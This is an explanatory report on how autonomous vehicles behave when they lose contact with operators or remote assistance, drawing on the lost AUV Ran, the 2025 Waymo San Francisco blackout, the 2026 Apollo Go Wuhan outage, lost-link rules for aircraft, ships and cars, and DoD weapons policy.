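The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes how the team built up each under-ice mission in stages, starting outside the ice and near the seabed before moving close to the ice. After Ran disappeared, they searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing. Unlike Autosub2's crew, they did not know where their vehicle was, and Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, compared the search to looking for a needle "without even knowing where the haystack is".

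Wåhlin had considered such a loss "a likely end for Ran" and preferred it to leaving the vehicle in a garage. The owner of a research submarine can reasonably accept a risk that would be unacceptable for an aircraft over a town, because nobody is aboard and few people are nearby. The vehicle had cost 38 million Swedish kronor, and the team could no longer use it on later expeditions.

The Autosub2, Autosub3 and Ran missions described here covered roughly 1,600 kilometres under ice shelves, with two losses, or one per 800 kilometres. At that rate, a 60-kilometre mission would succeed about 93% of the time. This estimate is rough because it combines three vehicles working in different conditions and leaves out Ran's other successful missions. Losses are also more likely than routine returns to attract attention.

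The university has since bought a replacement, Ran II, partly with insurance money. Evertiq's *Ny undervattensrobot ska kartlägga Antarktis glaciärer* (2026) reports that Ran II is due to join icebreaker expeditions to Antarctica in 2028 and 2030. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, it will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. Under ice, a vehicle that floats up after a fault can get trapped when it might have been able to turn back, so better decisions could matter a great deal.

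### Letting the vehicle judge its own risk

Some recent methods still assume a constant risk. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a simulated underwater robot collects data and sends it from certain points. It has the same chance of being destroyed at every step. If that chance is 0.1%, the robot has about an 89% chance of surviving 120 steps (0.999^120), the same as in the 60-kilometre example. It cannot make a step safer, but it can plan its route to limit how much data it would lose if destroyed. A robot under an ice shelf might have nowhere to send data until it came out.

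Other methods update the risk estimate as conditions change. *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026) uses a Bayesian network, which combines probabilities for linked causes, to estimate a surface vessel's risk of collision or grounding from its equipment, manoeuvrability and surroundings. These estimates help to choose the route. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) also applies risk estimates to surface vessels' routes, and cites a 2025 study by Kristensen and colleagues on how the choice of risk measure affects these vessels' decisions. For underwater vehicles, *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* proposes a network that lets the vehicle assess its own risk while under the ice.

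A network of linked causes addresses a weakness in the Autosub3 model, which judged each fault separately. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that underwater failures tend to spread between perception, planning and control, often growing as they spread. For example, a small navigation error could take a vehicle towards thicker ice, where it has less room to recover from a steering fault. Two faults that experts consider minor could then cause a loss together. But a network needs probabilities for these combinations, and there are still very few under-ice losses to estimate them from.

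A submarine that reassesses its own risk is harder to predict, like the survey drone with an on-board planner. If it turns back early and then fails to return, searchers will not know how far in it went. Autosub2 followed a fixed route, so searchers would have had a narrow line to search even without a signal from its beacon.

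## What happens when a whole fleet loses its human support at once?

Companies that run driverless taxis expect a person to respond quickly whenever a car requests help, whereas a team operating a submarine under ice expects to hear nothing from it. The taxis' human support can fail across a whole city if the connection breaks or too many cars request help at once. Fleets stopped in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan three months later.

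### How many cars can ten assistants help?

A driverless taxi drives itself and asks for remote assistance only when its software is unsure what to do. At the US company Waymo, "fleet response" agents answer these requests, according to Carrier Management (2025). Most cars need no help most of the time, so a small team can serve a large fleet as long as the requests arrive at different times.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and ten assistants, who take one minute per request. Each car requests help about once every 250 minutes, so the fleet makes about four requests a minute, and the assistants can handle ten. If the requests are independent, the standard formula for call centres gives less than a 1% chance that a request has to wait.

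Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and each car asks 20 times as often, or once every 12.5 minutes. The fleet now makes 80 requests a minute, and the assistants still answer only ten. A car that is waiting for an answer makes no new requests, so the number of stopped cars eventually levels off. After *t* minutes it is roughly

*S*(*t*) = 875 × (1 − e^(−0.08*t*))

The limit is 875 because the other 125 cars together make ten requests a minute (125/12.5), the most the assistants can answer.

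| Minutes since the lights failed | Cars stopped | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 290 | 29 minutes |
| 10 | 480 | 48 minutes |
| 30 | 800 | 80 minutes |
| 60 | 870 | 87 minutes |

Doubling the team to 20 would still leave 750 cars stopped in the long run. To keep up, the company would need more than 80 assistants, and about four of them would be busy on a normal day. Even if the lights came back after an hour and the cars requested help at their usual rate again, ten assistants would take almost two more hours to clear the backlog. Taking cars off the road works better, because with only 100 still driving, the fleet would make eight requests a minute, which the original team could handle.

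### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees the state's robotaxi services, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and waits for a reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Waymo later paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their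 depots in waves.

The figure of 7,000 counts how often the cars got across but doesn't measure how long they waited first. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. If all of these happened in the affected area, they average about two per car. In January, a Waymo representative told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company would not say how many cars had stalled.

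People who called Waymo also had to wait. The city's emergency department made 31 calls to the company's hotline for police and fire crews, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A passenger in a stopped car told Transport Topics (2025) that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes, got out and walked.

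At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and blamed the surge in requests for the delays in remote assistance and on the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The hotline was a poor backup because it became overloaded at the same time as remote assistance. The mayor got through almost immediately by contacting Waymo executives, The Voice of San Francisco reports, but a fire crew behind a stopped car can't do that. City staff ended up moving many of the cars themselves.

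### Were the answers late, or did the connection fail?

The blackout may also have weakened the mobile networks that connect the cars to their assistants, as people at robotics and driverless-car companies suggested in an article republished by LightSource. The article presents a statement from Waymo as apparent confirmation, but Waymo said only that cars "sought additional context" in limited instances. That description fits equally well if the cars' requests reached the company and then waited in a queue.

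Waymo attributes the stops to the backlog. Its order for cars to pull over and park supports this explanation, since a car can receive such an order only if its link works. The evidence therefore favors late answers as the cause of most of the stops, though lost connections may have caused some.

Waymo could use its records to determine whether its cars' requests for help waited in a queue or failed to get through. A request that reached the company at 6 p.m. and got an answer at 6:40 was in a queue, while one that never arrived points to a failed connection. The difference matters because more staff can shorten a queue but can't help a car they are unable to reach.

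The two problems can also make each other worse. If a weak network made each request in the earlier example take two minutes instead of one, the ten assistants could answer only five a minute, and about 940 of the 1,000 cars would end up stopped.

### What Waymo's critics wanted, and what it changed

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure". In the LightSource article, Spencer Penn, a former Waymo product manager, defended the cars for taking "the safe option" and pulling over, though many had stopped in the middle of traffic.

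Koopman's criticism fits the evidence well. Each car did roughly what its designers intended when it waited for confirmation, but more cars were waiting than the company's staff could answer. The company also had reason to expect a blackout. "California loses power all the time," Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

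San Francisco had warned about stopped cars more than two years earlier, in slides for an August 2023 meeting of the CPUC (2023). The city argued that growing interference from driverless cars would undermine already stretched emergency services. At one stage, the CPUC required companies to report collisions, but not details of cars that had stopped when they should have been moving. Without those details, a regulator would have struggled to see how stoppages grew with fleet size.

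Waymo said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current scale. It began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the number of requests, which is the right approach, but in the earlier example the cars would have to make only one request for every eight they made before ten assistants could keep up.

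Fewer checks may also let more mistakes through. Suppose one check in 5,000 stops a car from pulling out in front of somebody. Without checks, 7,000 crossings would lead to one or two such mistakes. Waymo has not published figures that would show whether the real number is higher or lower.

Koopman wanted regulators to go further and require robotaxi companies to prove they could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). He and Cummings both favoured extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025). A permit that ignores fleet size would not address the problem, because the queue for help depends on how many cars are in the fleet.

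Waymo has had trouble in San Francisco since then, though not from another blackout on that scale. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

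Waymo had already reduced its fleet when a storm flooded streets on 18 November, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes two cars that stopped in San Francisco, one blocking a junction. Withdrawing cars early probably helped, but the flood did not test whether the new software sends fewer requests for help at traffic lights that have lost power.

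### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis stopped on roads across Wuhan, in central China, and could not move. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web (2026).

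The police said all the passengers got out safely and nobody was injured. A commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that several drivers rear-ended stopped cars.

Passengers' accounts of the help they received differ widely. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of one passenger, who saw an on-screen message to stay inside with the seat belt fastened because staff should arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, and got out after the agent blamed a network fault. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system cut off each call, and the passenger had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

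The message on the screen makes sense if one car breaks down and a crew is nearby, but when a whole fleet stops, a passenger who follows it might spend hours in a live traffic lane. If a company has ten recovery crews and each needs half an hour per car, they can clear 20 cars an hour, so the last of 100 cars will be on the road for five hours. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that the outage stranded passengers for hours.

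### What caused the Wuhan outage?

After an initial inquiry, the police said a "system failure" had caused the cars to stop, but did not identify the system. Apollo Go's customer service staff told local media there were network abnormalities, according to EVMagz. Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that either a cloud communication problem or a software weakness could have triggered the cars' "safe stop" function.

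It is plausible but unproven that the cars stopped because they lost contact with the company's cloud platform. 凤凰网's July commentary states this as fact but gives no source. On 2 April, a city transport official promised to publish the results of an investigation. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause. 虎嗅网's late November article on the service's future, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), refers only to an abnormal stoppage.

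The cars almost certainly stopped for a shared reason. If a fleet of 1,000 had independent faults and each car stopped once in 1,000 hours, the company would see about one stop an hour, not 100 in an evening. A failed network, a faulty update or a mistaken command from the company could each stop many cars at once. A shared cause doesn't have to affect every vehicle. About one in ten of the drones at Sydney's drone show ended up in the harbour in a failure blamed on radio interference.

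The car whose SOS call went through evidently still had a voice connection, but it may have lost the data connection that its driving software used.

### The pause in permits and the proposed law

China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles after the outage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Regulators also told companies to check their systems and correct any problems, 虎嗅网 reports. By late July the authorities were granting permits again (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), including one to the company Momenta for tests in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*).

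Apollo Go's return to Wuhan has been slower. It suspended service across the city on 1 April. In August, some residents could order cars again in outlying districts, but FintecDaily reports that people in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. In November, 虎嗅网 reported that the company was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

On 4 August, China announced its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars. It takes effect on 1 July, presumably in 2027, and requires companies to manage safety from design through to operation, according to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). 凤凰网's July commentary describes a draft, completed in June, that requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If the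 final standard keeps this requirement, it will cover both an overloaded assistance centre and a lost connection.

Later that month, lawmakers began considering a revised road traffic safety law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This would make it clearer who is responsible when a car blocks a lane, if the authorities treat the stop as a violation. But if another company runs the car's assistance centre, the manufacturer could be responsible for a stop that happened because that company had too few staff.

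### Why stopping can be right for one car and wrong for a hundred

When a car is unsure whether a junction is clear, stopping avoids a possible crash and usually causes only a short delay. This is the reasoning behind the minimal risk condition. The delay stays short only if other vehicles can get past and someone soon moves the car.

Suppose a city has 2,000 junctions, a fire engine has to cross 20 of them, and stopped cars block junctions at random, no more than one car to each:

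| Stopped cars in the city | Chance that at least one blocks the route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 480 | Over 99% |

The crew can drive around one blocked junction, but as more junctions are blocked, the detours become blocked too. In a blackout, the cars are also likely to cluster where the signals are dark, which may be where people most need help. Each car's software may correctly calculate that stopping its own car is safer than crossing, because the calculation leaves out the other 479 cars.

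Stopped cars can also block each other, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed with some robotaxis in San Francisco. He argued that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. In the example with ten assistants, if the car at the front of a line is 300th in the queue for help and the car behind it is tenth, the second car gets its answer 29 minutes before the first. It still can't move, and the minute an assistant spent on it could have freed another car.

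### What police and fire crews needed to predict

To decide whether to wait for a stopped car, drive around it or try to move it, emergency crews in both cities needed to know when it would start again. A crew that knows a car will stay put for an hour can close the lane and plan another route. In a backlog like San Francisco's, however, a car may move as soon as its answer arrives. Ten minutes into the invented blackout, one car might be seconds from an answer while another that has just stopped faces a wait of 48 minutes, and the two would look identical from the street.

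The company can predict a car's wait much better than the crew can, because it can see the queue. At ten answers a minute, the 300th car in the queue will wait about half an hour. If Waymo's software tracked stopped cars, the company could have sent dispatchers a list of them with locations and estimated waits, and spared the dispatchers many of their 31 calls. The list would have needed regular updates, since one difficult request delays every request behind it.

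This method would not have worked in Wuhan if the cars had lost their connection or their software had failed. After a network failure, many cars might start moving again together when the signal returned. After a software fault, they might stay where they were until a technician reached them. The police could not tell which to expect without knowing the cause, and Apollo Go's first explanations to passengers were vague.

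## What should safety rules and designs require when contact is lost?

If a regulator required every driverless car that loses contact to stop and wait for a technician, fire crews could plan around the stopped cars, but one might block a fire station for hours. Letting each car judge when to move would probably clear more cars from the road, but crews would not know which cars would move.

The choice for every kind of unmanned vehicle is between a fixed response to lost contact, which is easy to predict but may suit the situation badly, and an adaptive one. Because the vehicle's software chooses an adaptive response at the time, that response may suit the situation better but is harder to predict.

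### The case for a fixed response

A fixed response to lost contact lets people who cannot talk to each other prepare for the same event. The operator, the controller and a helicopter pilot can all read the same published procedure before the flight. The controllers who tried published procedures in the FAA's Oakland simulation wanted each airport's procedure to stay the same.

A fixed response also makes other faults easier to notice. If every aircraft of one type holds its course for six minutes after losing its link, a controller who sees one of them turn after two minutes knows that something else has gone wrong. If the aircraft chooses its own response, the same turn could be the result of a fault or a sensible decision.

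Engineers can also test a fixed response more thoroughly than one that adapts to conditions. They need to fly only a handful of cases to test a plan with one route and three battery rules, but a planner that weighs wind, battery, terrain and traffic, each at ten levels, has 10,000 combinations.

### The case for an adaptive response

Designers have to write a fixed response before they know what will go wrong. Autosub2 was designed to float up after a serious fault. This response was predictable, but it probably trapped the vehicle under the ice. In the Oakland simulation, an aircraft delayed departures by keeping to its planned runway after the wind changed.

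Predictability mainly helps people who can get out of the way. A house cannot move, so its residents gain little from knowing that a drone will land on the roof. A drone that could detect the roof and land in a field instead would help them more.

Which response is safer depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. Suppose a fixed response suits the situation in 90% of lost links and an adaptive one in 98%, while people predict the fixed response correctly 93% of the time and the adaptive one 70%. Score the harm from an unsuitable response as 10 and the harm from a wrong prediction as *w*. If the two harms simply add up, the average harm per lost link is:

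fixed: 0.10 × 10 + 0.07*w* = 1 + 0.07*w*

adaptive: 0.02 × 10 + 0.30*w* = 0.2 + 0.30*w*

| Where the link fails | Harm from a wrong prediction (*w*) | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over empty farmland | 1 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| On a busy approach to an airport | 20 | 2.40 | 6.20 |

The two responses do equal harm when *w* is about 3.5. Below that, the adaptive response does less harm, so a rule that suits a submarine under an ice shelf may be wrong for a cargo aircraft among airliners.

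### Compromises between the two

A regulator could publish a short list of permitted responses and let the vehicle choose among them. In the earlier example of an aircraft flying at 110 knots, knowing its route reduced the area where it could be after six minutes from 380 square nautical miles to 22. With three possible routes, the area is at most 66 square nautical miles, about a sixth of the original 380. With ten, it could be as much as 220, which would make the list much less useful.

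The vehicle could also transmit a different transponder code for each response on the list, so that a controller would know which response to expect. If the transponder failed, the controller would still have only three routes to protect.

The information the vehicle uses to choose also matters. Suppose the survey drone lands in the northern field if its link fails north of the river, and in the southern field otherwise. It adapts to its position, but anyone who knows where it was when the link failed can work out where it will land. If it chooses by its own wind measurement instead, nobody on the ground can work out which field it will choose.

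Another compromise is to fix the vehicle's behavior for the first few minutes and let it adapt after that. A large aircraft could hold its course while controllers clear the airspace around it, then choose a landing site. The rule would need exceptions for rising ground or a failing battery, and people would have to know each exception to predict what the vehicle will do.

For an aircraft among other traffic, the best of these options is probably a short list of plans, with the choice among them based on shared information. This keeps most of the benefit of a fixed plan and avoids some of its worst outcomes. There is much less reason to restrict a vehicle's choices where nobody has to make room for it.

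### "It will do what we were told"

Even a fixed response is predictable only if several conditions are met. Shively and colleagues say that an aircraft whose link is interrupted must be able to continue flying "in accordance with the expectations of the pilot and air traffic control". This standard is demanding because it covers what people expect as well as what the aircraft does. The aircraft at Nogales could not have met it even with a working engine, because different people expected it to fly different routes.

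A prediction that the vehicle will follow the plan people know depends on four conditions:

| Condition | Illustrative probability | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects the loss | 0.99 | Lydd: it still received a heartbeat |
| The stored plan matches the one people know | 0.98 | Nogales: nobody shared the new route |
| The vehicle is able to follow the plan | 0.97 | Nogales: the engine had stopped |
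| The software carries the plan out | 0.99 | Stalker XE: a coding error overrode it |

If the conditions are independent, all four hold in 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 93%, of lost links. In roughly one loss in 15, the vehicle does something other than what people were told, although no single condition fails more than 3% of the time. Making the weakest condition hold every time would raise the total only to 96%. To reach 99%, each of the four would have to hold about 99.75% of the time.

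### When one fault breaks several conditions

Multiplying the probabilities can give the wrong success rate, because one fault may break more than one condition. In 1,000 lost links, the four conditions would fail 10, 20, 30 and 10 times. That would make 70 predictions wrong if the failures never coincided, but only 30, a 97% success rate, if they overlapped as much as possible.

Overlap between failures therefore raises the overall success rate, but it also makes some repairs useless. If all ten software failures happen on flights where the aircraft could not have followed the plan anyway, better software would correct none of those predictions, although the multiplication gives a gain of almost a percentage point.

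The average also hides the worst cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 losses begin with an electrical fault, and the aircraft cannot follow its plan in 25 of those and in five of the other 950. The average is still 97%, but the aircraft can follow its plan after 99.5% of ordinary radio failures and only 50% of electrical faults. If the other three conditions are unchanged, a controller who knows that the aircraft has also lost power should put the chance that it follows its plan at about 48%, not 93%.

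In its new code for autonomous ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, asks designers to plan for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as well as for single failures (*Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026). The code's main remedy is independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is higher. Two radios that share a battery would count as only one layer, because a battery failure would disable both.

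### What to require before departure

The crew should check the plan stored in the vehicle, not just their own copy. Software can do part of this by comparing the distance to each stored point with the vehicle's range. At Ballina, this comparison would have shown that the drone could not reach its home point.

An automatic check matters more when the crew is remote. Shively and colleagues note that airline pilots make errors fairly often but quickly catch most of them. Remote pilots may find this harder because they can't feel or hear the aircraft. A wrong contingency plan is even harder to catch because it has no effect until the link fails.

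Anyone who changes the plan should have to share the change before the vehicle leaves. One simple method is to number each version. If the controller has version 14 and the aircraft has version 15, the flight waits until they match. This would catch a change like the one at Nogales, but not a mistake in both copies.

Engineers should also test the plan by cutting the link in several ways. Switching off the aircraft's radio tests only one kind of loss and would have missed the problem at Lydd, so they should also freeze the control software, cut the station's power and block each direction of the link separately. To learn whether the aircraft can still be tracked after losing power, they have to cut its power too, preferably on the ground.

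Such tests are good at finding design faults but can't easily prove high reliability. If an aircraft passes 30 tests in a row, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 10% of the time. To show that it fails less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 passes, and they may have to start again after a software update.

### What to require when the link fails

The vehicle and the control station should each detect and announce the loss. The vehicle can warn controllers with code 7400, and the operator can telephone them. For the vehicle to detect the loss reliably, the heartbeat signal it monitors has to come from the equipment the operator is using. A heartbeat generated by a separate radio shows only that the radio works.

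The vehicle's tracking equipment should be among the last things it switches off. Suppose an aircraft whose engine has stopped has 120 watt-hours left in its battery, a transponder that uses 20 watts and a satellite terminal that uses 150. The battery could run the terminal alone for 48 minutes or the transponder alone for six hours. During a 15-minute glide, the transponder would use five watt-hours, or about 4% of the charge. Switching it off saves little power and can leave controllers without the aircraft's altitude or identity, as happened at Nogales.

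The vehicle should also delay large manoeuvres for as long as people need to prepare. The FAA simulations suggest six minutes for large aircraft, but that would be a poor rule for small drones. A better rule would state its purpose, which is to ensure that the people who have to move know the plan and have time to act on it. Regulators could then set the delay for each type of operation.

If the plan includes ending the flight, the design has to prevent this from happening by accident, and a brief dropout should never trigger a deliberate crash. Shively and colleagues list inadvertent activation as a risk of flight termination systems. They also point out that the pilot of an aircraft with nobody aboard is still responsible for people on the ground and in other aircraft.

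### What to require when contact returns

When the signal returns, an accident can happen if the operator is mistaken about whether they or the vehicle's software is in control. Shively and colleagues describe transfers of control between pilots or stations as particularly risky because people mistake the aircraft's mode or fail to coordinate, and each transfer adds to the total risk. Resuming control after a lost link is much the same, except that the operator takes over from the vehicle's software.

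If each resumption has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious error, a flight with 20 resumptions has about a 2% chance of at least one. This is another reason not to make the loss timer too short.

When contact returns, a safe procedure would keep the vehicle on its contingency plan until the operator has seen its current position and mode and deliberately taken control. It would discard commands the operator sent during the outage, since a command sent ten minutes ago may now be dangerous. The operator of an aircraft in controlled airspace should also agree on the new route with the air traffic controller first. Finally, the operator needs to be able to send commands that work once the link is back. The Stalker XE's operator regained contact but could not send the abort command again.

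Shively and colleagues assumed that each aircraft had a person in command and that nobody flew more than one at a time. When a whole fleet reconnects at once, one person cannot follow this procedure for every vehicle, so the vehicles should stay on their plans and return to normal control one by one, starting with those in the most danger.

### How the rules stand in December 2026

No single set of rules covers a vehicle that has lost contact. Aircraft, ships and cars have separate ones, at different stages:

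| Rules | Status | Response after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| **US rule for drones flying beyond sight** | Proposal of August 2025; final rule due by 7 December 2026 | The operator must have a lost link procedure |
| **ICAO standards for remotely piloted aircraft** | Applicable since 26 November 2026 | The contingency plan starts when the loss timer expires |
| **IMO code for autonomous cargo ships** | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | The ship enters a predefined fallback state if it can no longer operate within its approved limits |
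| **UN regulation on automated driving** | Adopted in June 2026 | The vehicle stops in a "mitigated risk condition" if it cannot continue |

#### Drones and larger aircraft

The FAA has written lost link routes into authorisations for particular flights by large aircraft, as it did before the Nogales crash. Part 108, its proposed rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, would replace case-by-case permission with a general framework. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and was still doing so on 3 December.

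According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal would require operators to ensure reliable communications and have procedures for lost links. Their drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, inside areas approved by the FAA. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds that operators would have to assess hazards before each flight and make sure they had good radio coverage. The approved boundary is a useful compromise because people outside it don't need to know which way a drone will turn if it reliably stays inside.

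An FAA fact sheet describes two levels of approval. Lower-risk operations with limits on fleet size and weight, including aerial surveys, would need a permit, and higher-risk ones would need a certificate. The two levels take some account of fleet size, as Koopman and Cummings wanted for robotaxis. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against standards the industry agrees on, which may end up containing much of the detail on lost links.

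Ryan reports that the proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, though not when arriving at or leaving an airport. A helicopter pilot might therefore have to avoid a drone that has lost its link and is about to turn for home. The drone would have lights and broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies it, but neither would show the pilot where it was going next.

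The FAA asked for more comments on these right-of-way rules in January. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft. A final rule could reduce the danger by requiring drones to broadcast that they have lost their link and, if possible, which response they have started.

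ICAO's new standards are more specific about the command link, and their requirements for monitoring, the loss timer and resuming control cover both detecting a lost link and recovering from it well. They do not ensure that the controller knows the aircraft's route. That knowledge depends on flight plans, published procedures and the pilot's call.

#### Autonomous ships

The IMO code comes closest to requiring a short list of planned responses. A ship's owner first defines its operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely, including where it has a connection. If the ship leaves that envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. Under the code, a ship can have several fallback states for different failures, and the steps for entering and leaving each one should also be predefined and testable.

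A ship that loses its link may be able to carry on without entering a fallback state. If one system fails but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the code calls this a "degraded state". After the same radio failure, a ship approved to cross open water without contact would therefore continue on its route, while another might stop. The captain of a nearby ferry could not tell which to expect without knowing what each ship's owner had planned.

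The code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, whereas the FAA's proposal would require some pilots to keep clear of drones. An unmanned ship that has lost contact therefore cannot assume that others will keep clear of it. It has to avoid collisions on its own or enter a state in which it does not endanger anyone.

Several of the code's provisions address problems seen elsewhere. If the owner changes how the ship operates, the relevant part of the risk assessment has to be repeated. The code's example is a control centre that takes on a second ship. Staffing decisions should allow for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. Under a similar rule, a robotaxi company would have to staff for a blackout or show that its cars could manage without extra help.

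The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). It is voluntary for now, but the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Until then, governments can try the voluntary code and learn from the results.

The code mostly sets goals and lets shipowners decide how to meet them. Panos Stavrakakis, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, supports this approach. In IMarEST's *MASS Code*, he argues that prescriptive rules can be "a huge barrier for efficiency and safety". Because the technology is changing quickly, a rule that specifies today's radio could prevent shipowners from fitting a better one.

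This argument is stronger for equipment inside the ship than for behaviour that other people have to predict. An owner's choice of radio does not confuse a passing ferry, but if ten owners choose ten different fallback states, the ferry's captain has to know all ten. Regulators could leave the choice of equipment to owners and still standardise the signal for a lost link, the list of permitted responses and the time before a large manoeuvre.

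#### Cars and lorries

The UN regulation on automated driving sets common safety requirements and a shared method of checking that vehicles meet them, UN News reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and officials amended its requirements on fallback and data recording before adopting it.

A parallel UN global technical regulation would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would have to show that the driving system can safely perform the entire driving task. A car that meets this standard should not need a remote operator to steer it out of danger when the link fails, but it might still stop and wait for advice.

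These requirements work best for faults in a single car. A manufacturer could show that each car stops safely without showing what happens when several hundred stop together. Monitoring after sale could reveal the problem if companies must report long stops as well as collisions. China's draft standard, which followed the Wuhan outage, deals more directly with a loss of human support.

### Weapons that lose contact

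When an armed vehicle loses contact, people need to be able to predict both where it will go and whether it will attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, set a limit on such attacks. It distinguished semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, from autonomous ones, which can select targets themselves.

The 2012 text required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle would not select and attack new targets if communications degraded or failed. The department replaced that text in January 2023, so weapon designers must now follow the newer version.

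The limit applied only to choosing targets. If an operator selected a truck and the link then failed, the weapon could still attack the truck, even if an ambulance had since parked beside it. The operator could also select a "specific target group", such as a column of vehicles, and the weapon could keep attacking that group after losing contact. The rule made the list of targets predictable, but it did not guarantee that an attack would still be justified when it took place.

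Another clause could stop some of these attacks. If a weapon could not finish in a time consistent with its commander's intentions, it had to end the attack or ask an operator for further input before continuing. If the link was down, the request could not get through, so the weapon had to stop. The shorter the time the commander set, the more protection the clause gave.

#### What the directive left open

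The lost-communications clause did not cover autonomous weapons, but the directive allowed some uses of them through the ordinary approval process. One such use was defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that a human supervised the weapon and it did not select people as targets. The supervisor of a gun on a crewed ship can be aboard, so supervision can continue even if the ship loses outside communications.

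Most other autonomous weapons needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before use in the field. If there was an urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive most of the conditions, but not the legal review. With approval, the US military could in principle field a weapon that selected its own targets while out of contact with its operators.

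The same officials had to make sure the design allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force". The directive did not require a person to make this judgment while the weapon was in the air. A commander might exercise it before launch by limiting the area, time and kinds of target, but it is debatable how much those limits are worth once the situation has changed.

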